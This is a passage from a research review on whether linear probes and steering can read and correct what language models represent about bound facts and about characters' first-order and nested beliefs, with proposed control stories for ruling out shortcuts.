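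The detector also misses errors that occur because the model has stored the wrong pair. In these cases, a faithful probe's output matches the wrong answer, and the probe's confidence counts as evidence for that answer. A more faithful probe can therefore be worse for detecting errors.

The researchers froze the probe in six models and changed the texts. The probe still detected errors better than the model's confidence did when the texts had new nouns and actions, new filler, or a different amount of interference, with an average advantage of 0.100. With two changes at once, the advantage remained in five of the six models. These figures don't measure how often the probe finds the right pair. The result for new vocabulary is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear how a classifier with a fixed list of action words can handle actions outside that list.

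Changing the model can be a bigger problem for a probe than changing the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through further training on code. The accuracy of a probe trained at the start fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of probes retrained along the way fell only to 79%. At least part of the original probe's drop therefore happened because it no longer fit the model's changed representations.

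To correct errors, Ravulapalli and colleagues steered the model towards the probe's answer. They changed the activation h at the last token to

h + 0.5 ‖h‖ u

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, and u is a vector of length one that points from the average activation for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer. When the two agree, nothing changes. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average.

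| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected using the probe's answer | Errors corrected using the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 18% |

Random directions of the same length corrected 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction matters. After steering, the models kept only 64% to 97% of the answers that had been right.

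Corrections from steering show that these directions affect the output, but they are poor evidence that the model had stored the right pair all along. When the researchers supplied the right answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave it in 94% of cases (last column), three times as often as when they supplied the probe's answer. Steering can evidently push the model towards an answer whether or not the probe could find that answer in the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha saw the same early in Pythia-1.4B's training, when steering towards the right answer corrected 239 of 298 errors and steering towards the probe's answer corrected 56.

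### Saying it again

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) study what they call *procedural hallucinations*, which are wrong answers to prompts that fully determine the right one. One of their prompts sets KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and then asks for KEY1. The filler contains the competing word a dozen times to make errors more likely. The researchers set aside outputs that aren't among about fifty candidate words. The remaining errors are *binding errors*, in which the model gives the wrong candidate.

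In the easiest of four conditions, a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B found the right word in 74% of binding errors.

| Prompt | Filler tokens per stretch | Model right | Probe right on binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| two keys, one value each | 256 | 20% | 74% |
| two keys, one value each | 512 | 0% | 39% |
| one key with three successive values, asked for the first | 256 | 7% | 35% |
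| one key with three successive values, asked for the first | 512 | 0% | 12% |

Karim and colleagues compare these results with a chance level of 2%, for guessing among fifty words. This baseline is too low, because the two-key prompt assigns only two values. If the model wrongly answers "banana", "apple" is the only other value. In the task as described, the question is always about KEY1, so a probe could succeed by finding the first value without matching it to a key. Asking about both keys, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did with their nouns, would rule this out. The 74% shows that "apple" is recoverable at the last token, but it is less clear that its link to KEY1 is too.

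Restating the pair every 128 tokens in the filler before the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler. On the one-key prompt, its accuracy rose from 0% to 76%. It did not work for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the one-key prompt with 2,048 tokens, where the model had largely stopped giving candidate words.

Restating the pair is useful for getting right answers, but it doesn't show which failure caused the wrong ones, because the model can use the new copy close to the question even if it had lost the original. Karim and colleagues describe controls that restate a wrong pair or something irrelevant, but report no results for them.

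Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a control of this kind. They restated the pair that the probe had decoded, without consulting the right answer, and accuracy rose by an average of 20 points across six models. Restating a wrong action in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, so the gain depends on the content of the restatement. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's gain of 41 points is puzzling, because the probe was right on only 14% of that model's errors in the main experiment, which leaves room for a gain of about 10. The two tests used different layers, which may account for some of the gap.

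### Beliefs are pairs that change

Most of these texts state a pair once, and it stays true. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried texts where a later instruction overwrites a pair and texts where a pair holds only inside a stated region. On Pythia-1.4B's errors, the probe was right 31% of the time for the first kind and 28% for the second, which they describe as close to the score for picking one of the listed actions at random. That baseline must then be higher than the main task's 12.5%. Stating the rule that later instructions replace earlier ones didn't help, as accuracy was 22% with the rule and 25% without it. Ravulapalli and colleagues had matched the difficulty of the tasks, so they attribute the loss to the kind of change involved.

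A false belief involves both kinds. When Ben moves the ball from the box to the basket, "basket" overwrites "box" for him but not for Anna, so "the ball is in the box" now holds only within Anna's view. To tell whether the overwriting applies to her, a model has to work out what she saw, which an ordinary list of pairs never requires.

Models can keep track of what a character believes, at least in short texts. Steele and colleagues told GPT-4o mini what colour a character believed an object to be, then had someone repaint it. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw the repainting, and the old colour 84% of the time when the character didn't. These figures describe the model's answers, though, and nobody has shown what a probe would read in the cases where the model got it wrong.

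Tang and colleagues found that models tend to treat an object removed from one box as gone from every box. When two boxes each held a pill and someone removed one of the pills, CodeLlama-13B also left out the other in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. A model might make the same mistake with the moved ball. It would then no longer represent Anna's belief about where the ball is, so even a faithful probe could not detect that belief.

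Errors also tend to follow a pattern after a value is overwritten. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models a stream of changing values for 46 categories and asked for the latest value in each. Average accuracy was 94% with three values per category and 3% with 300. In 56% of the errors, the model gave an earlier value from the same category, and in most of the rest it gave no value. The effect varied between models, and Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly as well on the latest values as on the first. Karim and colleagues saw later values tend to displace the first instead, but their filler kept repeating a competing value.

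Suppose Anna misses the ball being moved out of the box, but Ben knows about the move. Anna still believes the ball is in the box. If a model answers that Ben thinks so too, it may have given him Anna's belief or failed to update his own. Both errors produce the same answer and the same reading from a faithful probe. There is little room for such errors in a story with one move, but much more in a long email thread where the facts keep changing.

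Old values can mislead a probe even when the model makes no mistake. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed models on the boxes task and recovered an object's first stated location 54% to 87% of the time, but its current location only 0% to 29% of the time. Probes can still read some values after they change. In six models that tracked a variable through a Python program, a probe found the current value in many of the cases where the model answered incorrectly, about six to nine times as often as guessing among the values present would. But it never did better than the model's own output scores.

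The result on boxes is a reason for caution when using the standard story to test belief probes. In that story, the box is both the ball's first stated location and where Anna falsely believes the ball is. A probe that reads only the first stated location will be right about Anna whenever she misses the move, even if the model has assigned her belief to Ben.

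## Do the readings hold for new names, other characters and new wordings?

To rule out shortcuts such as reading the ball's first location, a researcher can change the story so that the shortcut's answer differs from Anna's belief. The model must also be able to follow the changed story, because a faithful probe will reproduce the model's mistakes.

### Seven changes to the story

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on stories like the original, in which Anna puts the ball in the box and leaves, and Ben then moves it to the basket. The objects and containers vary, and Anna sometimes watches the move, but she always comes first and Ben always moves the object. The researcher can choose whose belief to read, for instance by taking the activation at the end of a question about that person.

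| Test | Story | Whose belief? | A probe that reads bindings gives | A probe that uses a shortcut gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen names | Clara puts the ball in the box and leaves. Dev moves it to the basket. | Clara's | box | nothing reliable, if it has learned to recognise the word "Anna" |
| Exchanged names | Ben puts the ball in the box and leaves. Anna moves it to the basket. | Anna's | basket | box, if it assumes that Anna is the one who leaves |
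| Exchanged order | Ben moved the ball to the basket after Anna had put it in the box and left. | Anna's | box | basket, if it reads the first place mentioned |
| Second observer | Anna puts the ball in the box and leaves. Ben moves it to the basket and leaves. A dog carries it into the garden. | Ben's | basket | box, if it assigns the oldest location to everyone who is mistaken |
| Other character | The original story | Ben's | basket | box, if it reads the belief of whoever left |
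| Three characters | As with the second observer, but before the dog arrives, Carol moves the ball to the drawer and leaves. | Ben's | basket | basket or drawer at random, if it only separates the first character from the rest |
| Paraphrase | Anna puts the ball in the box and watches Ben move it to the basket. | Anna's | basket, after both "Anna thinks the ball is in the" and "Anna goes to get the ball from the" | box after "thinks", if it treats that word as a sign of a mistake |

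Testing the probe on unseen names shows whether it depends on particular words. Swapping the names changes both Anna's role and her place in the order, so a failure on that test is easier to interpret alongside the order test, where she keeps her role.

Adding a second observer is the hardest change for the kind of probe researchers have trained so far. In the original story, each belief is either up to date or one step behind, so the facts and whether the person missed the move are enough to determine it. When Anna and Ben are both wrong in different ways, the probe has to distinguish their mistakes. Adding Carol puts Ben's belief between the oldest and the newest, so the probe can't identify it by picking either of those.

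When the question asks about the other character, the story stays the same, so any difference in the reading must come from the change of person. The paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the person and the facts the same.

A probe that always gave the same place would get some of these items right. A better test pairs each item with one that has a different answer and counts the pair only if the probe gets both right. Guessing between two places would then get 25% of pairs right.

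### What models can follow

Ullman's 2023 alterations suggested early on that models might recognise the plot of a familiar test without working out what the character knows. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses new stories of the same kind. In one, a see-through box of toys is labelled as containing shoes. In another, a friend has told Jake to ignore the label, and in a third, Jake comes to a road sign but can't read. The study concludes that reasoning makes models more robust on such tasks.

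In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 open models from five families on stories that vary in two of the ways listed in the table, order and paraphrase. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he watches. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers also varied which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last. They used twelve plots with sixteen versions of each, for a total of 192 texts.

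For each text, they computed

log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. A positive score favours the garage, which is right only if David missed the move. In 14 of the 41 models, the score depended on what David had seen, after allowing for wording and order. That is a low bar, since a model could always favour the garage and still meet it by favouring the garage less when David watched.

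The best models chose the right place in 74.5% of the texts. The average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 613 people, who each read one text, were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. However, seven additional models, including 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, scored only 58% to 73%.

These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because Trott and colleagues left out closed models and took each answer straight from the next-word probabilities, without letting the model reason first. But probing requires access to a model's activations, so researchers have trained most belief probes on open models like the ones in this study.

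A model's success also depends on the kind of story. Steele and colleagues used three-sentence texts in which an observer sees one of two painters at work. Three models with about 7 billion parameters reliably named the colour that fit what the observer should believe, whichever painter came last, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Researchers should therefore check that a model can follow the stories used for a probe, rather than rely on its score on another benchmark.

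### The effect of "thinks"

In the study by Trott and colleagues, both people and models chose the garage more often after "David thinks" than after "David goes to get the wine". People often say that someone "thinks" something when it is doubtful or false, so the word itself suggests a mistake. The size of this effect in people was near the middle of the range for models. The effect of what David saw was larger in people than in any model.

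*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* followed seven models through training on the same texts. It reports accuracy for each combination of wording and knowledge, which is enough to work out how often OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage. The figures are averages over copies of the model saved during its initial training, including early ones that had learned little.

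| End of the text | David missed the move | David saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 68% | 50% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 30% | 22% |

David's knowledge changed these shares by 8 to 18 percentage points, while the wording changed them by 28 to 38. A probe trained only on texts that end with "thinks" could pick up the effect of that word along with David's belief, and might be much less accurate on texts with the other ending. Later training improved the finished model's answers when David had missed the move and the text did not say "thinks", but the bias after "thinks" remained.

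The verb also matters when the belief belongs to the user. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true information than on false with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points less accurate with "I seriously doubt". When the models checked the facts in their written reasoning, they did worse on false beliefs, so reasoning may help with Ullman's alterations but reduce accuracy elsewhere.

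A model may also not work out what a character knows until it is asked. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested models on stories in which a character acts on information they couldn't have. The models mostly overlooked such errors by default, but did clearly better when told to focus on what characters know. A probe that reads activations before any question is asked could fail for the same reason.

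### Asking about Marta

The developmental study also tested the models' answers about the other character. It kept all 192 texts and changed only the name in the last sentence, so that the model had to give the place where Marta thinks the wine is or where she goes to get it. Marta moved the wine herself, so the correct answer is always the fridge.

At the end of the first stage of training, OLMo 2 13B gave the garage a higher probability when the text said that Marta "thinks". The probability was also higher when David had missed the move, although his absence does not affect what Marta knows.

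The model may have bound David's belief to Marta, or it may have registered that somebody in the story was mistaken without binding the mistake to anyone. Either way, a faithful probe could read "garage" for Marta. Anyone who trains a probe on David's beliefs and tests it on Marta's therefore needs to know first how the model answers questions about her.

The model usually named Marta correctly when asked who had moved the wine to the fridge, but it also tended to name her when asked who had put the wine in the garage. Its success on the first question therefore doesn't show that it distinguished the two characters, since it could have answered correctly without binding Marta to the move.

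### Which tests have researchers run on probes?

No published study seems to have trained a belief probe on one character in a story and tested it on another, or deliberately kept some names out of training. The stories in BigToM have many protagonists, so probes trained on them work across names to some extent, but the studies don't report accuracy on new names separately.

| Test | Probes for characters' beliefs | Nearest related result |
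|---|---|---|
| Unseen names | none found | Dawlah and colleagues' probes for who did what were much less accurate on new pairs of people. |
| Exchanged names | none found | Prakash and colleagues exchanged characters' tags inside the model, and its answers changed as predicted. |
| Exchanged order | none found | Feng and colleagues' probe for plain facts often failed when the countries came in a different order from the people. |
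| Second observer | none found | In Prakash and colleagues' stories, two characters know different things, but neither is mistaken. |
| Other character | none found | CoSToM decoded both parties' beliefs in a negotiation, but with low accuracy. |
| Three characters | none found | Feng and colleagues' probe barely separated the second person from the third. |
| Paraphrase | Bortoletto and colleagues found that most changes to the prompt lowered accuracy. | Steele and colleagues' router worked with new verbs. |

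The router result is the most encouraging evidence that the readings hold for new wordings. Steele and colleagues used sentences with "believes" to find the directions that select a character's belief. The same directions worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so they don't depend on a single verb. The researchers tested only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all three wordings state the belief outright.

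*CARD* already has the data for a test on a new protagonist. Of its 444 scenarios, 294 have one of the two lever operators as the protagonist and 150 have the traveller. The researchers could train the probes on the lever operators and test them on the traveller. That test would change the protagonist's role as well as identity, so training on one lever operator and testing on the other would be a useful comparison.

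*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) ran a test of this kind on characters that the model plays. The researchers gave a model seven personas and trained a separate linear probe to predict each persona's preferences among tasks. They then tested each probe on the other personas. A probe trained on one persona could predict another's preferences only because the two like the same tasks, so the researchers also measured how well the first persona's preferences predicted the second's. The probes predicted better than this baseline for every pair.

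Tests on story characters need the same comparison. If Anna and Ben agree in 70% of the stories, a probe that keeps reading Anna's belief will be right about Ben's 70% of the time. Only stories where they disagree can show whether the probe has switched to Ben.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers have tested probes for a model's own beliefs much more thoroughly. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and the probes did well on their data. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they tested the probes on negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would get about 50%. Training the probes on other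 negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why such failures are hard to prevent. Training a truth probe requires statements whose truth is settled. Such statements also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online, so a probe could learn to detect either property instead of truth.

Probes for characters' beliefs have an advantage here because researchers can give Anna any belief and know the correct label. Her belief doesn't have to match the first location or the belief of whoever left, so researchers can remove most of these coincidences by writing more varied stories.

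Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it should respect logic and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding should work across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on beliefs, to produce its output.

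Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their criteria for the model's own beliefs. If we apply them to attributed beliefs, coherence covers the paraphrase test, and uniformity would require the same decoding method for Anna, Ben and Clara. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses from one subject to another as a different decoding method. By that standard, a probe that reads the order of mention fails if its output has to be reversed whenever Ben comes first, even though the activations contain the information.

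Uniformity comes in degrees and depends on the tools available. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes for more complicated statements, such as "A and B", worked better in later layers. A probe fixed to one layer would not account for this change. A method with a rule for choosing the layer for each kind of statement could be uniform even though the layer changes.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to the model's own beliefs. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, and since negation is a test of coherence, the weakness that Levinstein and Herrmann found has not entirely disappeared.

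*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that truth probes succeed on some subjects and fail on others because models have both general and subject-specific directions for truth. A probe's success on a new subject then depends on how closely its direction matches the one for that subject. A similarity measure that accounts for how the activations vary predicted this success with an R² of at least 0.95. A researcher could compute the same measure between a probe for Anna's belief and one for Ben's.

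### A poor probe or a missing representation?

A defender of belief probes could reply that a probe that fails on a new character was just badly trained. The model may represent every character's belief in the same way, and a better probe would find that shared representation. Mendozza and Søgaard's result supports this reply, because the truth directions were consistent across subjects when the training data were varied. Proving that a representation is missing is also hard, since no researcher can try every probe.

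Some failures do have trivial causes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained truth probes on plain text and tested them on statements in a chat format. In Llama, the probes' accuracy fell to chance in layers 24 to 30, but they still worked in deeper layers. The chat format also shifted the probes' scores without changing the direction that separates true from false. Suppose that true statements score +1 and false ones −1 in plain text, so the probe divides them at zero. If the chat format adds 3 to every score, the probe classifies every statement as true and is right half of the time, even though true statements still score higher than false ones. Researchers should therefore try several layers and check whether the probe still ranks true statements above false ones before concluding that it has failed.

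A good score after retraining the probe on the new character, Ben, is hard to interpret. It shows that the activations contain something that predicts Ben's belief in those stories, but this might be another shortcut. Training on many characters, orders and wordings, then testing on a character left out of training, is more informative. If narrow training was the problem, accuracy on the new character should rise.

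If the probe is of the wrong kind, more varied training could lower its score on the original stories. For example, a linear probe that reads only an order tag has no signal to learn from once both orders are equally common. More data won't help it, but a probe that compares tags could still succeed because the representation is there. The defender's reply doesn't account for this possibility, which the binding experiments make likely.

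Interventions can show whether the model uses one representation for several characters. A researcher would find the directions that control the model's answers about Anna, then swap the activations along those directions in questions about Ben. If the model's answers about Ben change as predicted, the two characters share a representation, and a probe that works only for Anna reads it poorly. If they don't change, but directions found separately for Ben do control the answers about him, the model has a representation of Ben's belief that the first probe could not have read.

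Finding no effect would be weaker evidence. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that general truth directions detect truth across many subjects but steer the model less well than subject-specific ones. A probe might therefore read every character's belief from directions that have little influence on the model's answers.

A missing representation is the best explanation when the model's answers are wrong and every kind of probe fails too. OLMo 2 13B's answers about Marta would be a good test. If they are wrong, and neither varied training nor a probe that compares tags can recover "fridge" as her belief, the model probably never attributed that belief to her.

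The cause matters less to someone who already relies on the probe. The people in a new email thread usually have names and roles that were not in the training stories, so a badly trained probe can misread their beliefs even if a better one would read them correctly.

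## Do the readings hold for beliefs about beliefs?

The people in an email thread also have beliefs about what the others believe. A customer may wrongly think that the supplier thinks the invoice is paid. An overseer may want to know both what the supplier believes and what the customer thinks the supplier believes. Psychologists call a belief about the world *first-order* and a belief about someone's first-order belief *second-order*, and each further "thinks" adds one to the order.

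Nesting makes binding harder because the order of the people matters. "Anna thinks Ben thinks the ball is in the box" and "Ben thinks Anna thinks the ball is in the box" contain the same people, object and container, and differ only in who holds the outer belief and who holds the inner one. A tag that links Anna to the box can't express this difference. The model has to tie the box to an ordered chain of people, and a probe has to recover the order.

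The original story can't test whether a probe reads second-order beliefs. Anna misses the move, so she thinks the ball is still in the box and that Ben thinks so too. Ben knows she missed it, so he thinks she thinks the ball is in the box. Both second-order beliefs match Anna's own belief about the ball, so a probe that reads only her own belief would score 100% on either of them.

### A story with three answers

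Suppose instead that Anna puts the ball in the box while Ben watches. Ben goes outside, and Anna moves the ball to the basket, unaware that he is looking through the window. Both go home, and a dog carries the ball into the garden. In a second version, Anna notices Ben at the window.

| Question | Anna doesn't notice Ben | Anna notices Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the ball? | garden | garden |
| Where does Anna think it is? | basket | basket |
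| Where does Ben think it is? | basket | basket |
| Where does Anna think Ben thinks it is? | box | basket |
| Where does Ben think Anna thinks it is? | basket | basket |

In the first version, the facts, Ben's belief and what Anna thinks Ben believes are all different. The story needs three places for this, because with only two, at least two of the three would match. Without the dog, for example, Ben's belief would match the facts.

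### Second-order questions with first-order answers

Steele and colleagues tested second-order beliefs in the appendices to their study of the value slot and the router. In their text, Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is really red. The model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The two statements come in random order, as in the main experiments.

Base models, which have had no instruction training, failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters and tended to give the true colour. Instruction-trained models failed below about 7 billion parameters and passed above it, and the largest made no errors. The prompt also strongly affected the results.

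| Model | Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | the text alone | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | solved examples first | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | solved examples first | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, base | steps to follow: Ben's belief, then Anna's view of it | 99% and 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | the question alone | 94% |

Steele and colleagues conclude that the base models can represent second-order beliefs but need a cue to do so. Their task makes this hard to establish, because the correct answer, "blue", is also what Ben thinks. A model could ignore the words "Anna thinks", report Ben's belief, and get every item right.

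The same is true of a second version, in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another then moves it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97% on it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 88% on the cup task, fell to between 57% and 65%, and its answers depended heavily on which place the text mentioned first.

### A shared slot and a separate router

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the directions that control first-order answers also controlled second-order ones, with a transfer score of 0.90, where 1 is full control. Transfer from second-order to first-order answers was 1.00. The model seems to use the same value slot for both orders. The slot doesn't distinguish a belief from a fact, so it probably doesn't distinguish levels of belief either. A probe that reads the slot can recover the colour, but not who holds the belief or who attributes it to them.

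The router may encode whether a belief is first-order or nested. To test this, Steele and colleagues used a deception story with three colours, in which the nested belief differs from the first-order one. Only the base version of Qwen2.5-14B could follow the story well enough, and it needed solved examples. The directions that select the nested belief had no effect when the researchers used them in place of the first-order router, and the reverse also failed.

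Steele and colleagues call these findings preliminary because each comes from a single model, and the model isn't the same for all of them. Their companion paper provides some support from other kinds of nesting. In it, they found a shared slot and a new router for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting inside somebody's belief. The result for the painting inside a belief held in three model families. But none of these cases has one person thinking about another, so they don't show that a router can separate "Anna thinks Ben thinks" from "Ben thinks Anna thinks".

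### Four beliefs that rest on one event

A question can contain several layers of belief but require tracking only one. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move and know that the others watched it too, a reader can ignore most of the names and answer with the place the cake was moved to.

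To measure this, the researchers split the chain of names into *prefixes*: Amy alone, Amy and Ben, Amy to Carol, and Amy to Dan. For each prefix, they find the latest event that settles the belief. The question's *effective order* is the number of different events:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

Here k is the number of names and s_j is the event that settles the prefix of length j. In the cake example, k is 4 but r is 1. In the window story, Anna's moving the ball to the basket settles her own belief. An earlier event, the ball going into the box, settles her view of Ben's belief, because she thinks that is the last thing he saw. The effective order is therefore 2. If she notices Ben, the move to the basket settles both beliefs and the effective order is 1.

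The researchers applied this measure to the deepest questions in three existing benchmarks and found that few had as many settling events as names.

| Benchmark | Names in the chain | Average effective order | Questions with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

In Hi-ToM, 54% of the missing layers arise because an added character saw the same deciding event as the others, and another 33% because characters were present at different times but nothing relevant happened in between. In the remaining 13%, a single statement in the story settles several layers. For 85% of the four-name questions, the right answer matches the object's real location or the answer for a shorter prefix of the names.

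A question with a low effective order can still be valid, since a reader may have to work out that everybody saw the last move, but a high score on such questions is hard to interpret. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 scored 100% on Hi-ToM with a method that builds each character's perspective from the previous character's. On new questions with full effective order, You and colleagues found that the same method averaged 55% with four other models.

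Those new questions were difficult for both models and people. The models in this table answered without extended reasoning, and the twenty people could not reread the stories.

| | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names | 5 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four frontier models, average | 74% | 45% | 44% | 20% | 22% |
| People | 58% | 32% | 58% | 7% | 12% |

With extended reasoning, the models' average rose to 61% for four names and 58% for five. Claude Opus 5.5 got 35% of the questions right when it had to write its own answer and 89% when it could choose from seven options, so the low scores reflect the question format as well as what the models can work out.

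### Shortcuts in tests on people

Psychologists ran into the same problem earlier. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, examined the evidence that most adults can follow four or five levels of nesting. One question from this literature has nine levels and asks whether a statement about a shopping trip is true or false. People could follow only part of the chain, starting from either end, and fourteen of the sixteen possible shortened chains give the same answer as the full one.

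Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which more of the characters have different views. In one, a child's drawing moves around a house and garden while five relatives come and go. People answered 80% of five-level questions correctly with the old stories and 17% with the new ones. Guessing among the seven options would get 14%. The new stories might have been confusing, so in a second study the researchers offered £10 for getting everything right, encouraged people to take their time and built up to the hard question one level at a time. Accuracy was 45%, compared with 15% without this help. The new questions are therefore solvable, and people probably scored well on the old ones largely because they could shorten the chains.

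The new stories still allow a shortcut, because following the first three or four names leads to the right answer. Wilson and colleagues could not prevent this without making the stories much longer or more complicated.

### A depth control for probes

Wilson and colleagues propose that a test of nested beliefs must be able to detect people who reason at a lower level than intended. A test of a probe must likewise detect when the probe reads a lower-level belief. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for what Anna thinks Ben thinks, using texts like the one about the cup. A probe that reads Ben's own belief would be correct on all of these texts, so it would pass the depth-two test even though it reads a depth-one belief.

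The window story can serve as a control if the researcher also swaps the names, so that Ben moves the ball and Anna watches from outside.

| Who looks through the window? | Does the other person notice? | Anna thinks Ben thinks | Ben thinks Anna thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | no | box | basket |
| Ben | yes | basket | basket |
| Anna | no | basket | box |

In all three stories, Anna and Ben each think the ball is in the basket, but it is really in the garden. A probe for what Anna thinks Ben thinks should give "box", "basket" and "basket", from the top row to the bottom. If it reads either person's own belief about the ball, it gives "basket" every time and gets the top row wrong. If it reads the ball's first location, it gives "box" every time and gets the other two rows wrong. A probe might also detect that one person underestimates what the other knows, without binding this to Anna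 or Ben. It would then give the same answer for the top and bottom rows and get one of them wrong.

A set of three stories should count as passed only if the probe gets all three right, which guessing between the two containers would achieve one time in eight. Swapping the containers in half of the sets would keep either word from being the usual answer. A linear probe could still pass by adding up two clues, that Ben was the one outside and that nobody noticed, so the test needs several plots, with some held out of training. The model must also be able to follow the stories, as with changes of name or wording.

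Each extra level of belief adds shortcuts to rule out. If the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, the answer has to differ from the facts, from each person's own belief, and from what Anna thinks Ben thinks, what Ben thinks Carol thinks, and what Anna thinks Carol thinks. A single story doesn't have to rule out every shortcut, as long as no shortcut works across the whole set. You et al. also check their questions for shortcuts, but they compare the answer only with the answers for shorter prefixes of the chain, the first and last person's own beliefs, and the facts. Their check would miss a model that dropped Anna and answered what Ben thinks Carol thinks.

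### Interventions at depth three and beyond

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained a probe on beliefs nested three or more deep. The dataset in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* includes second-order questions but nothing deeper. However, You and colleagues also used interventions to examine how Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answer their questions.

They blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story at a time. When the model answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settles the full chain reduced the probability of its answer by an average factor of about 18 million in Gemma and 180,000 in Qwen3. Hiding all the paragraphs that settle shorter prefixes of the chain reduced it by a factor of only about 3 in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen3.

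When the models were wrong about a four-name chain, they often gave the answer that would be right for a shorter prefix of the chain. Such answers made up 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's. Across all errors of this type, the paragraph for the shorter prefix usually mattered most, and hiding the paragraph for the full chain made almost no difference. A faithful probe would presumably read the shallower belief in these cases.

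Such errors would leave few examples for training a deep probe. On questions with two or more names that no shortcut on the researchers' list could solve, both models were right only 10% of the time. They got 64% and 56% right when a shortcut worked. A probe trained on the questions a model gets right would therefore have many training examples in which a simpler reading gives the same answer.

In another experiment, You and colleagues copied activations between three-name questions that differed in one name. Information about the changed name went straight from that name to the last token, at similar layers whether the name came first, second or third. Copying activations at the other names had little effect. The model apparently doesn't pass a partial result from one name to the next. It may still combine the names in stages at the last token, and the researchers say their experiments don't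 rule out intermediate nested representations.

### One mechanism or one for each level?

The shared slot and separate router have two possible explanations. The model may have one operation for "what this person thinks" and apply it again for each name. It could then in principle handle new depths of nesting, and a probe that followed the operation might too. Alternatively, training may have produced one selector for first-order beliefs and another for second-order beliefs, in which case the model and the probe might not handle third-order beliefs.

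In the body of their paper, Steele and colleagues describe nested belief as reapplying one-level machinery, but their appendix describes a family of routers, one for each order. The shared slot fits either description, because the same slot could hold the colour however the model selects it. The separate router seems to favour a selector for each level, but the search looks for directions that distinguish the nested belief from the first-order one. If the model represents the question as "Ben thinks" plus an added "Anna thinks", the search could find only the added part, which would have little effect on first-order questions. According to the companion paper, the method can't show whether a new router is built from simpler ones.

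The base models' scores are some evidence against a mechanism that repeats automatically. Solved examples raised Qwen2.5-7B to 95% on first-order questions about beliefs and facts but left it at 11% on second-order questions. If the model can apply the same operation twice, examples alone are not enough to make it do so.

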